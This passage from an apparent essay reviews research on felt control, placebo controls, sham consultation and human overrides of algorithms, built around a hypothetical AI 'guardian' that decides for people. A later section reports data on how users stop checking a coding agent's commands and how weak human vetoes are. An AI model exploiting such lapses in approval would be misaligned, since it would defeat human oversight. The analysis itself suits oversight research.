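Ratings of performance and control diverged at high levels of automation. Participants could see that the cursor was doing better, but they stopped attributing the improvement to themselves. The comparator model could explain this. As the computer's share grew, participants got less useful feedback on their own steering, and the position they were setting drifted further from the bar's centre. At some point, the difference between where they expected the cursor to be and where they saw it became too large to miss. Ueda and colleagues point out that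 participants could also have made this comparison after the trial, so the result doesn't show whether their sense of control came from prediction or later inference.

The threshold probably depends on the task. Ueda and colleagues expect it to be higher for something like a tanker, which responds so slowly that its crew can hardly tell what their own steering has done. By the same reasoning, it would be lower where people can easily see what the machine has changed.

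### Separate decisions and continuous steering

Participants felt less in control from the first increase in automation in the aircraft task, but only near the highest levels of automation in the joystick task. The most obvious difference between the tasks is that the aircraft's autopilot visibly took over whole steps, so participants saw a heading they had not chosen. In the joystick task, the computer blended its movements with theirs, and nothing on the screen distinguished the two.

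People can also tell more easily whether a machine has changed a single decision than whether it has changed a stream of small movements. If someone chooses a heading of 40 degrees and the aircraft turns to 60, she knows the machine has overridden her choice. A person who nudges a joystick several times a second can't check every nudge against the cursor's movement, so she judges mainly by whether the cursor is in the right place.

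In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) taught people that moving one finger produced one tone and moving another finger produced a different tone. Later, each movement also made a robot hand move either the same finger or the other one. Binding was stronger for the tone people expected than for the other tone, but only if the robot moved the same finger they had moved. People seem to follow the whole chain from action to result, so a machine that reaches the result they want by steps they did not intend may still weaken their sense of agency.

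Most decisions that an open guardian would make about people's lives are more like choosing a heading than steering. A student either gets into medical school or does not, and she would know whether she had applied and notice if the guardian overruled her choice. We therefore cannot safely infer from the joystick task that people with a tenth of the control over such decisions would feel they had most of it. In continuous activities, such as driving or playing an instrument, a guardian might do much of the work without making people feel less in control, even if it had told them in advance that it would. Both conclusions are inferences from very simple tasks.

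### Whether binding measures agency

If binding measures only the belief that one event caused another, it is a weaker measure of agency than its name suggests. Suzuki, Lush, Seth and Roseboom tested this in 2019 by using virtual reality to compare otherwise closely matched events with and without an intentional action, as NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes. They found the same amount of binding in both cases and concluded that it may simply reflect how people combine sights and sounds that seem to share a cause.

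Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment and found that the gap shrank more when people acted than when they were passive. Because this differed from the original result, FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists the replication as failed in its entry *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*. But *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) compared people's estimates after three types of triggering event, and its results supported the critics.

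The intermediate position that causation produces binding, and one's own action adds to it, fits more of the evidence. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports experiments with adults and with children as young as six. Participants judged the delay between two events to be shorter when the first caused the second than when the two were unrelated, even if the experimenter caused the second event. The delay seemed shorter still when participants caused it themselves.

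The strongest evidence for the role of intention was that the perceived gap between movement and tone grew instead of shrinking when a magnetic pulse caused the movement. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation that doesn't require intention. If people expect a certain gap between a cause and its effect, the gap they perceive shifts towards the expected one, whether it would otherwise have seemed longer or shorter. In the baselines of Haggard and colleagues, people noticed the twitch 83 ms late but the key press only 6 ms late. Judged separately, the key press and the tone would therefore seem 259 ms apart, and the twitch and the tone only 182 ms.

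When the events came together, the first gap shrank to 198 ms and the second grew to 240 ms. An expected gap of about 220 ms would explain the direction of both changes. Both gaps went slightly past 220 ms, but this may be noise, since only nine people took part.

Other results cast doubt on the link between binding and prediction. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that the tone's shift did not depend on whether people could predict which tone they would hear. This conflicts with the comparator model and seems to conflict with the robot-hand result of Caspar and colleagues.

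A brain–machine interface, which reads brain signals and uses them to drive a device, made a more direct test possible. In the 2025 study *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, the interface detected the participant's intention to close a hand and then stimulated the muscles. The resulting movement set off a tone. The researchers could skip either the intention or the movement. Neither change affected when the tone seemed to occur, but skipping the intention made the movement seem to occur later. This suggests that intention binds to movement more than to what the movement causes.

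Averages may also hide large differences between people. *Intentional binding: an unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, describes 35 people who showed the usual effect as a group. But more than half of them had an average shift in the opposite direction for either the action or its outcome, so a measure like this can't show how much agency a particular person feels.

The dispute has little bearing on the joystick results, which rest on ratings. It matters more for the aircraft experiment, which had few ratings and relied more on the binding results. But anyone defending a purely causal account would still have to explain why binding fell across the first three levels, when the same button press put the command into effect at each one. Participants may have come to see the computer as the real cause of the manoeuvre. If so, binding reflected their belief about who was responsible,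 which is close to what the researchers wanted to know.

### AI assistants and felt control

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, think that the sense of agency affects whether people accept AI. They suggest that explaining a system's decision makes users feel more in control, and so more willing to accept the system. They cite a study in which people who felt less agency found a system less acceptable. It is less certain that explanations make users feel more in control, since Bohlen and colleagues found that explaining their bicycle model hardly changed how many people chose it.

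Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The people who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. Someone who tells an AI assistant to write a letter or book a flight is in a similar position to those giving orders. If the result carries over to machines, she may feel that she did less than if she had written a worse letter herself, even though she decided what the letter should achieve.

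A simple signal can restore some of the sense of agency. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. They warned participants that the circle would sometimes stop regardless of the key, and it did so on 86 percent of trials. In half of those automatic trials, the circle flashed white when people pressed the key. People felt more in control of stopping the circle when it flashed, although the flash had nothing to do with where it stopped. The designer of an assistant could therefore make users feel more in control without giving them more control. Pagliari and colleagues accept that such illusions raise ethical questions, but think they may be worthwhile if they keep an operator alert.

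### Momentary feelings and lasting rule

These experiments measure whether people feel they caused something, not whether they accept how it came about. Airline passengers have almost no sense of agency over the flight, and they usually don't mind. A prisoner tying his shoes has a full sense of agency over that task but may still hate being in prison. The finding that a small share of control feels like control therefore doesn't show whether people would tolerate an open guardian that left them that share.

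In the joystick task, the researchers told people to keep the cursor centred, and the computer worked towards the same goal. Its help made people feel more in control because it produced the result they were trying to get. A guardian might be very good at getting results that some people don't want, and its success would then give them no reason to feel in control.

Experiments in which people act together suggest that this difference matters. The 2019 review by Wen and colleagues describes pairs in which one person decided and the other followed. Both felt strongly in control when they shared an intention, but when their intentions conflicted, the follower felt much less in control than the person who decided. If people respond to a guardian in the same way, those who share its aims might feel in control even while following its decisions. A small retained say would then matter most to people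 who disagree with the guardian, although they are also the people for whom it is least likely to be enough.

Ueda and colleagues' experiment was also short, at about 20 minutes, and participants did not have to make long-term plans around the automation or wonder whether they would ever regain control. The sense of agency people feel during a few seconds of steering might fade over years as they learned how little they could change with their share of control, or they might get used to having less of it.

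Another result in the review suggests that people may not notice losing control as it happens. When people learned a motor skill alone and then began to share control with a partner, their sense of agency did not change. When they started with a partner and then took over alone, it rose sharply, although they performed no better. Their partners were human and the task was small, so this is only a hint about machines. But if the same holds under a guardian that takes over gradually, people could still feel in control as their share shrank, and realize how much control they had lost only if they regained it.

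## Experiments with controls and consultations that change nothing

When the computer took over the joystick task completely, participants still felt some control over the cursor. Other researchers have studied this kind of nominal control directly by giving people controls that do nothing, controls that they never use, and chances to speak that cannot affect the decision.

A dummy control does nothing even when someone uses it, whereas a working control left unused would have had an effect if she had used it. Someone who never uses her control can't tell which kind she has.

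Dummy controls are common. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York deactivated its crosswalk buttons long ago and that office thermostats are often dummies too. The psychologist Ellen Langer, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, thinks such buttons help people because doing something usually feels better than doing nothing. The experiments support this idea less well than its popularity suggests.

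### A stop button that hardly anyone pressed

*Urban Stress* (1972), by the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer, describes experiments in which students worked while loud noise came on at unpredictable moments. The experimenter gave some students a button and told them it would end the noise. He said they were free to press it but that he would prefer them not to, and hardly anyone did. Afterwards, all the students tried some puzzles, some of them insoluble, and proofread a text. Those who had been given the button kept trying the insoluble puzzles for longer and missed fewer errors.

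People adapted to the noise fairly well while it lasted, and the button made its difference afterwards. Popular accounts often get this timing wrong. Squash Magazine, for instance, says the students with the button worked better during the noise. Both groups heard the same noise, so the difference must come from what they believed about it. Perhaps a student with a button could relax because she knew the noise would never get worse than she was willing to bear.

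Since hardly anyone pressed the button, a dummy button would have worked just as well. The experiment therefore shows that believing one has a way out helps, but the belief doesn't have to be false. The groups were small, though, and each session lasted less than an afternoon.

The button also offered much more than a little control, because it would have ended the noise. Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977), in *Effects of personal causation and perceived control on responses to an aversive environment*, compared people who could start the noise, people who could stop it and people who could do both. They summarized the result in their subtitle as "the more control, the better". In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, a 2-percentile limit on adjustments was almost as popular as a 10-percentile limit. People may care more about how much control they have when they are trying to escape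 something unpleasant than when they are adjusting a number.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer's 1975 paper *The Illusion of Control* made dummy controls famous. She defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others were handed one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, people who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

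The asking price may not measure confidence in winning. The tickets showed football players, so people who chose their ticket may have wanted to keep a favourite player. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020), who had expected the effect to be robust, raise both objections in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* and report 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people.

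In the first seven experiments, people played lotteries with numbers or colours that they had either picked themselves or been assigned at random. Those who picked didn't feel more likely to win, and they didn't bet more money. Two more experiments used chocolates that looked identical, and people who picked one didn't expect to enjoy it more. The second used real chocolates, and people who picked one didn't enjoy it more when they ate it either.

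These measures could detect an effect of real control. In a tenth experiment, people received 50 cents and bet some of it on a number from one to six. When every number had a 35 percent chance of winning, people who chose their number and people who didn't both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 percent and people knew them, those who chose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

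Klusowski and colleagues then asked people to estimate the chance that their box, one of several identical boxes, contained a dollar, and this time they found a difference.

| Boxes | True chance | Average estimate if chosen | Average estimate if assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| Three | 33.3% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| Four | 25% | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Three, with a reminder that the chances were equal | 33.3% | 35.7% | 33.7% |

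This looks like Langer's illusion, but it can arise even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the odds. Suppose one person in five believes that the middle of three boxes has a 50 percent chance of winning, and everyone else thinks all three have the same chance. If people choose, all the believers take the middle box, and the average estimate is 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.7 percent. If a computer assigns the boxes, only a third of the believers get the middle one, and the average is 33.3 percent. Choosers seem more optimistic by more than three percentage points, which is about the difference in the experiment with three boxes.

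The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. A third of them in one experiment and a quarter in the other already gave the boxes unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal. People who had chosen a box did not give their favourite a higher chance than people who had not chosen did, so choosing revealed a belief that some people already held.

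Telling people in these experiments that all the boxes were equal came close to telling them in advance that their control did nothing, since it implied that choosing a box couldn't help them. Most people believed the boxes were equal, and the choice then made no difference to them. A minority still believed otherwise, though some of them may have been careless. When asked in a multiple-choice question whether their box was more likely to win than the others, only 5 percent of choosers and 7 percent of non-choosers said yes.

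People didn't always want a choice that made no difference, either. In the experiment with real chocolates, 152 other participants could pick one themselves or have one picked at random, and 69 percent chose the random pick. In Delaware, by contrast, most of the people who paid nothing for control still bet on themselves when the odds were equal. Unlike picking among identical chocolates, betting on one's own answer involves some skill.

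Others had doubted Langer's result earlier. Presson and Benassi pooled the experiments in 1996 and found an effect, but it was larger when people judged how well they could predict an outcome than how well they could control it. Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber had run four experiments in 1995 to replicate Langer's findings, and the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites them as a reason to think the effect is less robust than her paper implied.

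Collins's post *The illusion of the illusion of control* explains an objection from Gino, Sharek and Moore. People who have no control can err only by overestimating it, so an experimenter who studies only such cases will always find an illusion, even if people who have a lot of control underestimate it just as badly. The same caution applies to the joystick task under full automation, where participants could err only by overestimating their control.

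None of this refutes Glass and Singer. Klusowski and colleagues measured whether people expected to win or to like a chocolate, while the noise experiments measured how people coped with something unpleasant. An unused button might calm someone without making her think any outcome is more likely.

### Placebo settings for social media

Social media companies offer settings such as "see fewer posts like this", and users can rarely check whether they work. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested such settings with interviews and an online experiment. Participants browsed a feed of tweets with a slider marked "popularity". For some of them, the slider only put the tweets in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

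Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 American adults in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). Each participant browsed a feed for 60 seconds and then rated it.

| What the screen offered | People | Share who used it |
|---|---|---|
| No setting, newest posts first | 66 | – |
| No setting, posts in random order | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 32% |
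| Placebo slider | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swapped the first two threads | 150 | 29% |

The five groups were almost equally satisfied. The largest gap, between the working slider and the randomly ordered feed, was only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Further experiments with a total of 123 regular Twitter users found effects just as small.

The earlier slider may have been useful even when it didn't sort by popularity. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, and participants could see more only by moving the slider. Hsu and colleagues let everyone scroll. If this explains the difference, part of the original placebo effect came from the slider's real ability to show more posts.

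The design also separated several reasons why a placebo setting might please people. They might expect it to improve the feed and then see what they expect. They might enjoy clicking, which is why one group got the nearly useless swap button. They might value having a control even if they never use it, or like seeing posts in random order. Only the first explanation got much support. People who used the placebo slider were a little more likely to feel in control (12 percent against 8), and people who felt in control were more satisfied. People who had the slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one.

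This is weak support because people chose whether to use the slider. The researchers adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, but someone in the mood to explore may both move the slider and enjoy the feed. The plausible range for the placebo slider's effect on felt control also just includes zero. The working slider barely helped anyone, so perhaps few people wanted to sort their feed by popularity.

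Regular Twitter users who had a slider and ignored it felt more in control, but they did not enjoy the feed more. The unused button in the noise experiments had a much clearer benefit, probably because it offered a way to escape an unpleasant noise, while people don't need to escape a minute of tweets.

### A say that cannot change the decision

Consultation, like a button, can have no effect on the outcome. Psychologists call a chance to state one's views "voice", and the voice effect is that people judge a decision fairer if they had this chance. The obvious explanation is that they hope to influence the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether voice still makes a decision seem fairer when people have no such hope.

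In one experiment, the experimenter set a goal for how much work 179 students should do on a task. Some students could give their opinion before he set the goal, others could give it only after he had announced it, and the rest were not asked. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when their opinion could no longer change the goal, still judged it fairer than those who were not asked.

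The students' ratings of their own control explained only part of the voice effect. Lind and colleagues concluded that people value being heard both because it may get them a better result and because it shows that the person in charge takes them seriously. People can value being heard for the second reason without falsely believing that they have influence. But some students who spoke after the decision may still have hoped that the experimenter would change his mind, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain without that hope.

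People may not even have to speak to feel that a procedure is fair. *Action or opportunity*, a thesis from Rice University, reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to give an opinion predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually giving one did not. As with the stop button, people benefited from an option they left unused.

Voice can also be a poor substitute for a share in the decision. In *The effects of participation and feedback favorability on perceptions of fairness*, groups of five solved problems with varying amounts of control over how the group decided. Having a share in the decision tended to make the procedure seem fairer, but only when the group was then told it had done well. When people who could only offer input were told the same, they thought the procedure less fair.

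### When people notice that nobody is listening

Robert Folger found that giving people a say can make them less satisfied. In *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977), participants worked over several rounds while someone else divided the earnings and gave them less than a fair share. Some could tell this person what division they would consider fair, and others could not. When the share stayed equally unfair in every round, those who had spoken were less satisfied than those who had not. In addition to the low pay, they could resent having asked for a fair share and been refused. This result became known as the frustration effect.

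The students in the goal-setting experiment had less reason to feel this way. They spoke once, about a goal that was not obviously unfair, and the experimenter gained nothing by ignoring them. Folger's participants, by contrast, could see in each new round that speaking had achieved nothing.

De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied the same problem in a workplace. They call it pseudo-voice when a manager asks for opinions without intending to consider them. They surveyed a Dutch healthcare organisation, where 137 of 325 employees answered questions about how much say they were offered, whether their manager took account of it, how often they spoke up and how much conflict their team had. Employees who were offered a say generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker the more they thought their manager ignored them. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict with their colleagues.

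The survey supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that pseudo-voice silences employees and makes them fight. Few of these employees felt ignored, as their average rating of managers' disregard was 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 7. Being offered a say was linked to speaking up more, and through that to less conflict, but this link was detectable only for ratings up to 2.47. The benefit faded above that, which isn't evidence that a sham consultation does more harm than none. The survey also took place at one time, so conflict may have made people stop speaking up instead of the other way round.

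Employees don't always notice a sham consultation. The 14 managers who answered the same questions admitted to slightly more disregard (2.50) than the employees perceived, but the comparison is unreliable with so few managers. The placebo sliders were also hard to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves when the slider did not do what they expected.

A dummy control can harm people who rely on it, even if they never detect it. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook setting that claimed to share data with "Friends Only" but also shared it with apps those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. They also cite research in which people shared more when they had finer control over what they shared. People who feel in control may therefore take risks they would otherwise avoid.

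People who discover how a system really works don't always stay angry. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, showed 40 Facebook users how an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. More than half hadn't known it existed, and their first reaction was surprise and anger. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before and felt more in control of the site. But this discovery was less insulting than learning that a control was fake, because nobody had asked them to steer the algorithm. They could also respond by changing how they used the site.

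### When an empty say comforts people

Having a say that changes nothing seems to comfort people most when it offers a way out of something unpleasant or shows them that somebody is listening. It does little when they have nothing to escape and no reason to think their choice matters, as with identical lottery boxes. It is most likely to backfire when the results are bad, the same person repeatedly ignores them, and they think the invitation to speak was insincere. No experiment varied all of these conditions, so this pattern is an interpretation of separate results.

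Almost all the effects were measured within minutes or hours. Participants browsed the feeds for a minute, and the noise, lottery and voice experiments each fitted into one session. Eslami and colleagues followed people for months, but without a comparison group. The Dutch employees had worked for their organisation for 11 years on average, so their answers are the best evidence about long experience, but the researchers questioned them only once. Nobody in these studies used a dummy control for years, so the comfort may not last that long.

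A guardian that tells people everything could not offer comfort that depends on a false belief. It would have to tell them which buttons do nothing, and Klusowski and colleagues' results suggest that most people would then stop valuing those buttons. Medicine offers a partial exception, since placebo pills can help patients who know the pills are placebos, as Hsu and colleagues note. But feeling less pain after taking an inert pill is very different from accepting an authority after pressing an inert button, and none of the feed experiments told people beforehand that their slider was fake.

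Two of the comforts could still work if a guardian were fully open about them. It could give people a working stop button and ask them not to use it without good reason, as Glass and Singer did. It could also listen to people after it has decided, and tell them that the decision is final. The responses of the students who were heard only after the decision suggest that this might still seem fairer than not being heard, though their experiment involved one goal for one task. Applying either result to a guardian is an inference.

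Even an honest consultation might look like a sham to the people consulted. Suppose a guardian asks each person for an opinion once a week, considers every answer, and changes its decision one time in a hundred. The chance that a person sees no change in a year is 0.99⁵², or about 59 percent. For most people, the year would therefore look exactly like pseudo-voice. Among 10,000 people, though, about 100 opinions would change a decision every week, and the guardian could publish those cases to show everyone that opinions affected its decisions.

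## Field records of how people use a right to override

Companies and courts have for years recorded what people do when they may overrule an algorithm. These people usually have much more control than the forecasters who could move a figure by 2 percentiles, because they can reject the algorithm's recommendation outright. Many reject it often and make worse decisions as a result. Others approve almost every recommendation, so their right to refuse has little effect.

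### Managers, merchants and judges who overrule the machine

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms paid for weeks of training, but half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, so a recruit who stayed was valuable. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it.

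The researchers then asked what happened when managers went against the ratings. For each person a manager hired, they counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant who went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions she could have made to get her exception rate. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires two yellows passes over six greens with each hire, so she makes 12 exceptions, the most possible. If she hires one green and one yellow, she passes over five greens, and her exception rate is 5/12, or 42 percent. The average rate was 22 percent.

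Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, which suggests that managers didn't make exceptions mainly because they had learned something useful in the interview. They may simply have liked the applicant. Among the 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job tenures 6 to 7 percent shorter. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that managers at the 10th percentile of exception rates would hire people who stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired by managers at the 90th.

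Nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also do not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green had declined looks like an exception. As a check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds chosen ahead of them and about 4 percent longer than the yellows, though the 4 percent estimate is imprecise. The researchers could also measure output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that the exceptions were more productive.

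An experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts gives firmer evidence that overrides cause losses. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The loss came from products with mature or declining sales, while overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing.

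Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who made bail decisions in 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants and could consider only the risk that someone would miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. An algorithm scored these risks and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

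A judge who releases fewer people will see fewer of them offend, even if she chooses them badly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 83 percent of her defendants, they asked how many people would have offended if the algorithm had released the 83 percent with the lowest scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe whether they would have offended if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released the kind of people whom strict judges detained. The researchers used these differences between judges to estimate how often everyone below a given score would have offended.

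On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 percent of the usual rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These figures depend on extrapolating misconduct rates to people whom no judge released, but several methods of doing so gave similar results. Counting only missed court dates or only new crimes also gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the main measure hid some part of the task that the judges did well.

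### Why some overrides help

In a yes-or-no decision, an override corrects a mistake if the machine was wrong and creates one if it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then

change in accuracy = *r* × (2*w* − 1)

where *r* is the share of decisions a person overrides and *w* is the share of those in which the machine was wrong. Overriding helps only if *w* is more than half. Someone who overrides at random will find the machine wrong no more often than usual, so with a machine that errs 10 percent of the time, *w* is 10 percent. To break even, she has to pick out cases in which the machine errs five times as often as it normally does. If it errs 1 percent of the time, she has to find cases with 50 times the normal error rate. With the open guardian imagined earlier, which made one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions, the factor would be 5,000.

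To find such cases, a person needs private information, meaning facts the machine lacks, such as Professor Glotz's broken leg. She must also be able to tell which of her facts matter.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool that helps them by condensing hundreds of items from public records into one risk score. For a time, the tool miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with the welfare system, so workers saw wrong scores. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Workers had heard the call, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in its summary of the study that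 they could also look up the correct history themselves.

This is good evidence that people can notice a faulty machine, though it does not show that the workers' decisions made children safer than correct scores would have. Missing a child in danger is also much worse than investigating needlessly. If it is nine times as bad, a worker should investigate whenever she thinks the chance of danger is above 10 percent. A simple count of errors would then include many overrides that were the right decision.

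Having private information was not enough for bail judges to override the algorithm well. The best and worst judges overrode it about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts that it left out. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court officers. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

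The car-parts merchants fit the same pattern. They may succeed with growing products because the tool has little sales history for those products, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more. For an old product, the history already contains most of what she knows. If she adjusts for it again, she makes an error that forecasters call double counting.

Sales forecasting in companies also suggests that large corrections tend to be more useful than small ones. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews field studies, including one of a British healthcare company where large adjustments improved forecasts more often than small ones. At a British pharmaceutical company, large downward adjustments helped, while upward ones, especially small ones, made forecasts worse on average. A manager who makes a large change has probably heard about something specific, such as a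 supply shortage. Small changes are more often tinkering. Some managers adjust a forecast to show that they have reviewed it, or to give colleagues the smooth curve they like.

The field evidence fits poorly with the idea of letting people make only small adjustments, because a limit of 2 percentiles allows tinkering but forbids the larger corrections that usually have a good reason behind them. Limiting how often people may override, but not by how much, would fit the evidence better. Hoffman and colleagues mention capping the number of exceptions as one option for firms.

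Another reason for firms to keep a person in charge is that an algorithm can make an absurd mistake that anybody would notice. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall the automatic pricing that pushed a textbook to $23 million, and another failure that put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Overrides that catch such mistakes depend on somebody still checking the algorithm's decisions. They are rare and valuable, and a study of average accuracy can easily miss them.

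### People who stop checking

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies, and so failing to notice or act on signs that it is wrong. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a bad recommendation despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which she fails to act because the machine did not alert her. The same person can show both automation bias and its apparent opposite, algorithm aversion. A bail judge might ignore an accurate score because a defendant reminds her of a notorious case, and accept an inaccurate one late in a long shift.

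Routine approval is a related habit, in which someone who must confirm each action confirms nearly all of them without much thought. It is hard to recognise from approvals alone, because someone who approves everything a very reliable machine proposes may have read each proposal and found nothing wrong.

Recent records from software agents show this habit in detail. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action, such as running a command that deletes files. This resembles the third level of the aircraft experiment, where the computer made the choice and the person only put it into effect.

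Users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a single step, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39 percent of its plans for whole tasks, where they were asked what the work should achieve. Most single steps are probably safe, which explains some of the difference.

To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software swapped one ordinary request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

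The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed. With a veto each, they would together have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding a human veto to the automated one would have raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because a mistake in the test environment could not damage anything of theirs. The published comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the automated checker would each have blocked, and it comes from Anthropic, which was explaining a change to its own product. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated checker involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different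 work.

Many users had already given up most of their control over the agent's commands. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran the agent from a command line had written rules that let it run some commands without asking permission, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off. In August, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for individual and small-team subscribers, who could still switch back.

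An earlier Anthropic study looked at how these habits change with experience. According to notes on it by jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. In the study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual change as growing trust, but adds that some users may just have been changing a default that never suited them. People who complete 750 sessions probably also differ from beginners in other ways.

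Experienced users, however, interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. They seem to have given up approving every step in favour of intervening when they choose. This still gives them control and may be a better use of their attention, but it works only if they are watching and can recognise a mistake in time.

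Watching a machine gets harder to justify as the machine improves. At the error rate assumed above for an open guardian, someone reviewing one of its decisions a day would take about 27 years, on average, to see one serious mistake. The testers' attention lapsed within an afternoon. Their task was small and very different from overseeing a guardian, but the lapse suggests that a right to approve each of a guardian's decisions would probably become a formality within weeks.

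### When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

A person and an AI working together are less accurate when the person overrides the AI too much or checks it too little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Their measure, *g*, is much like the *d* used in earlier sections. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64, but it did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone in each experiment, the person or the AI.

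Combining people with the AI gave better results than people alone when people were better at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that someone who is good at a task is also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong.

Most of those experiments used older systems. The same researchers have since built an automated review in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments, but only those on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report its October 2026 results in *AutoAnalysis*. The review covers 420 papers, which hardly overlap with the earlier set but give nearly the same results. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results were relevant to the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The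 researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the AI agents may remain.

The standard is also slightly harsh. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the combination has to beat that higher score. This probably explains only a little of the shortfall.

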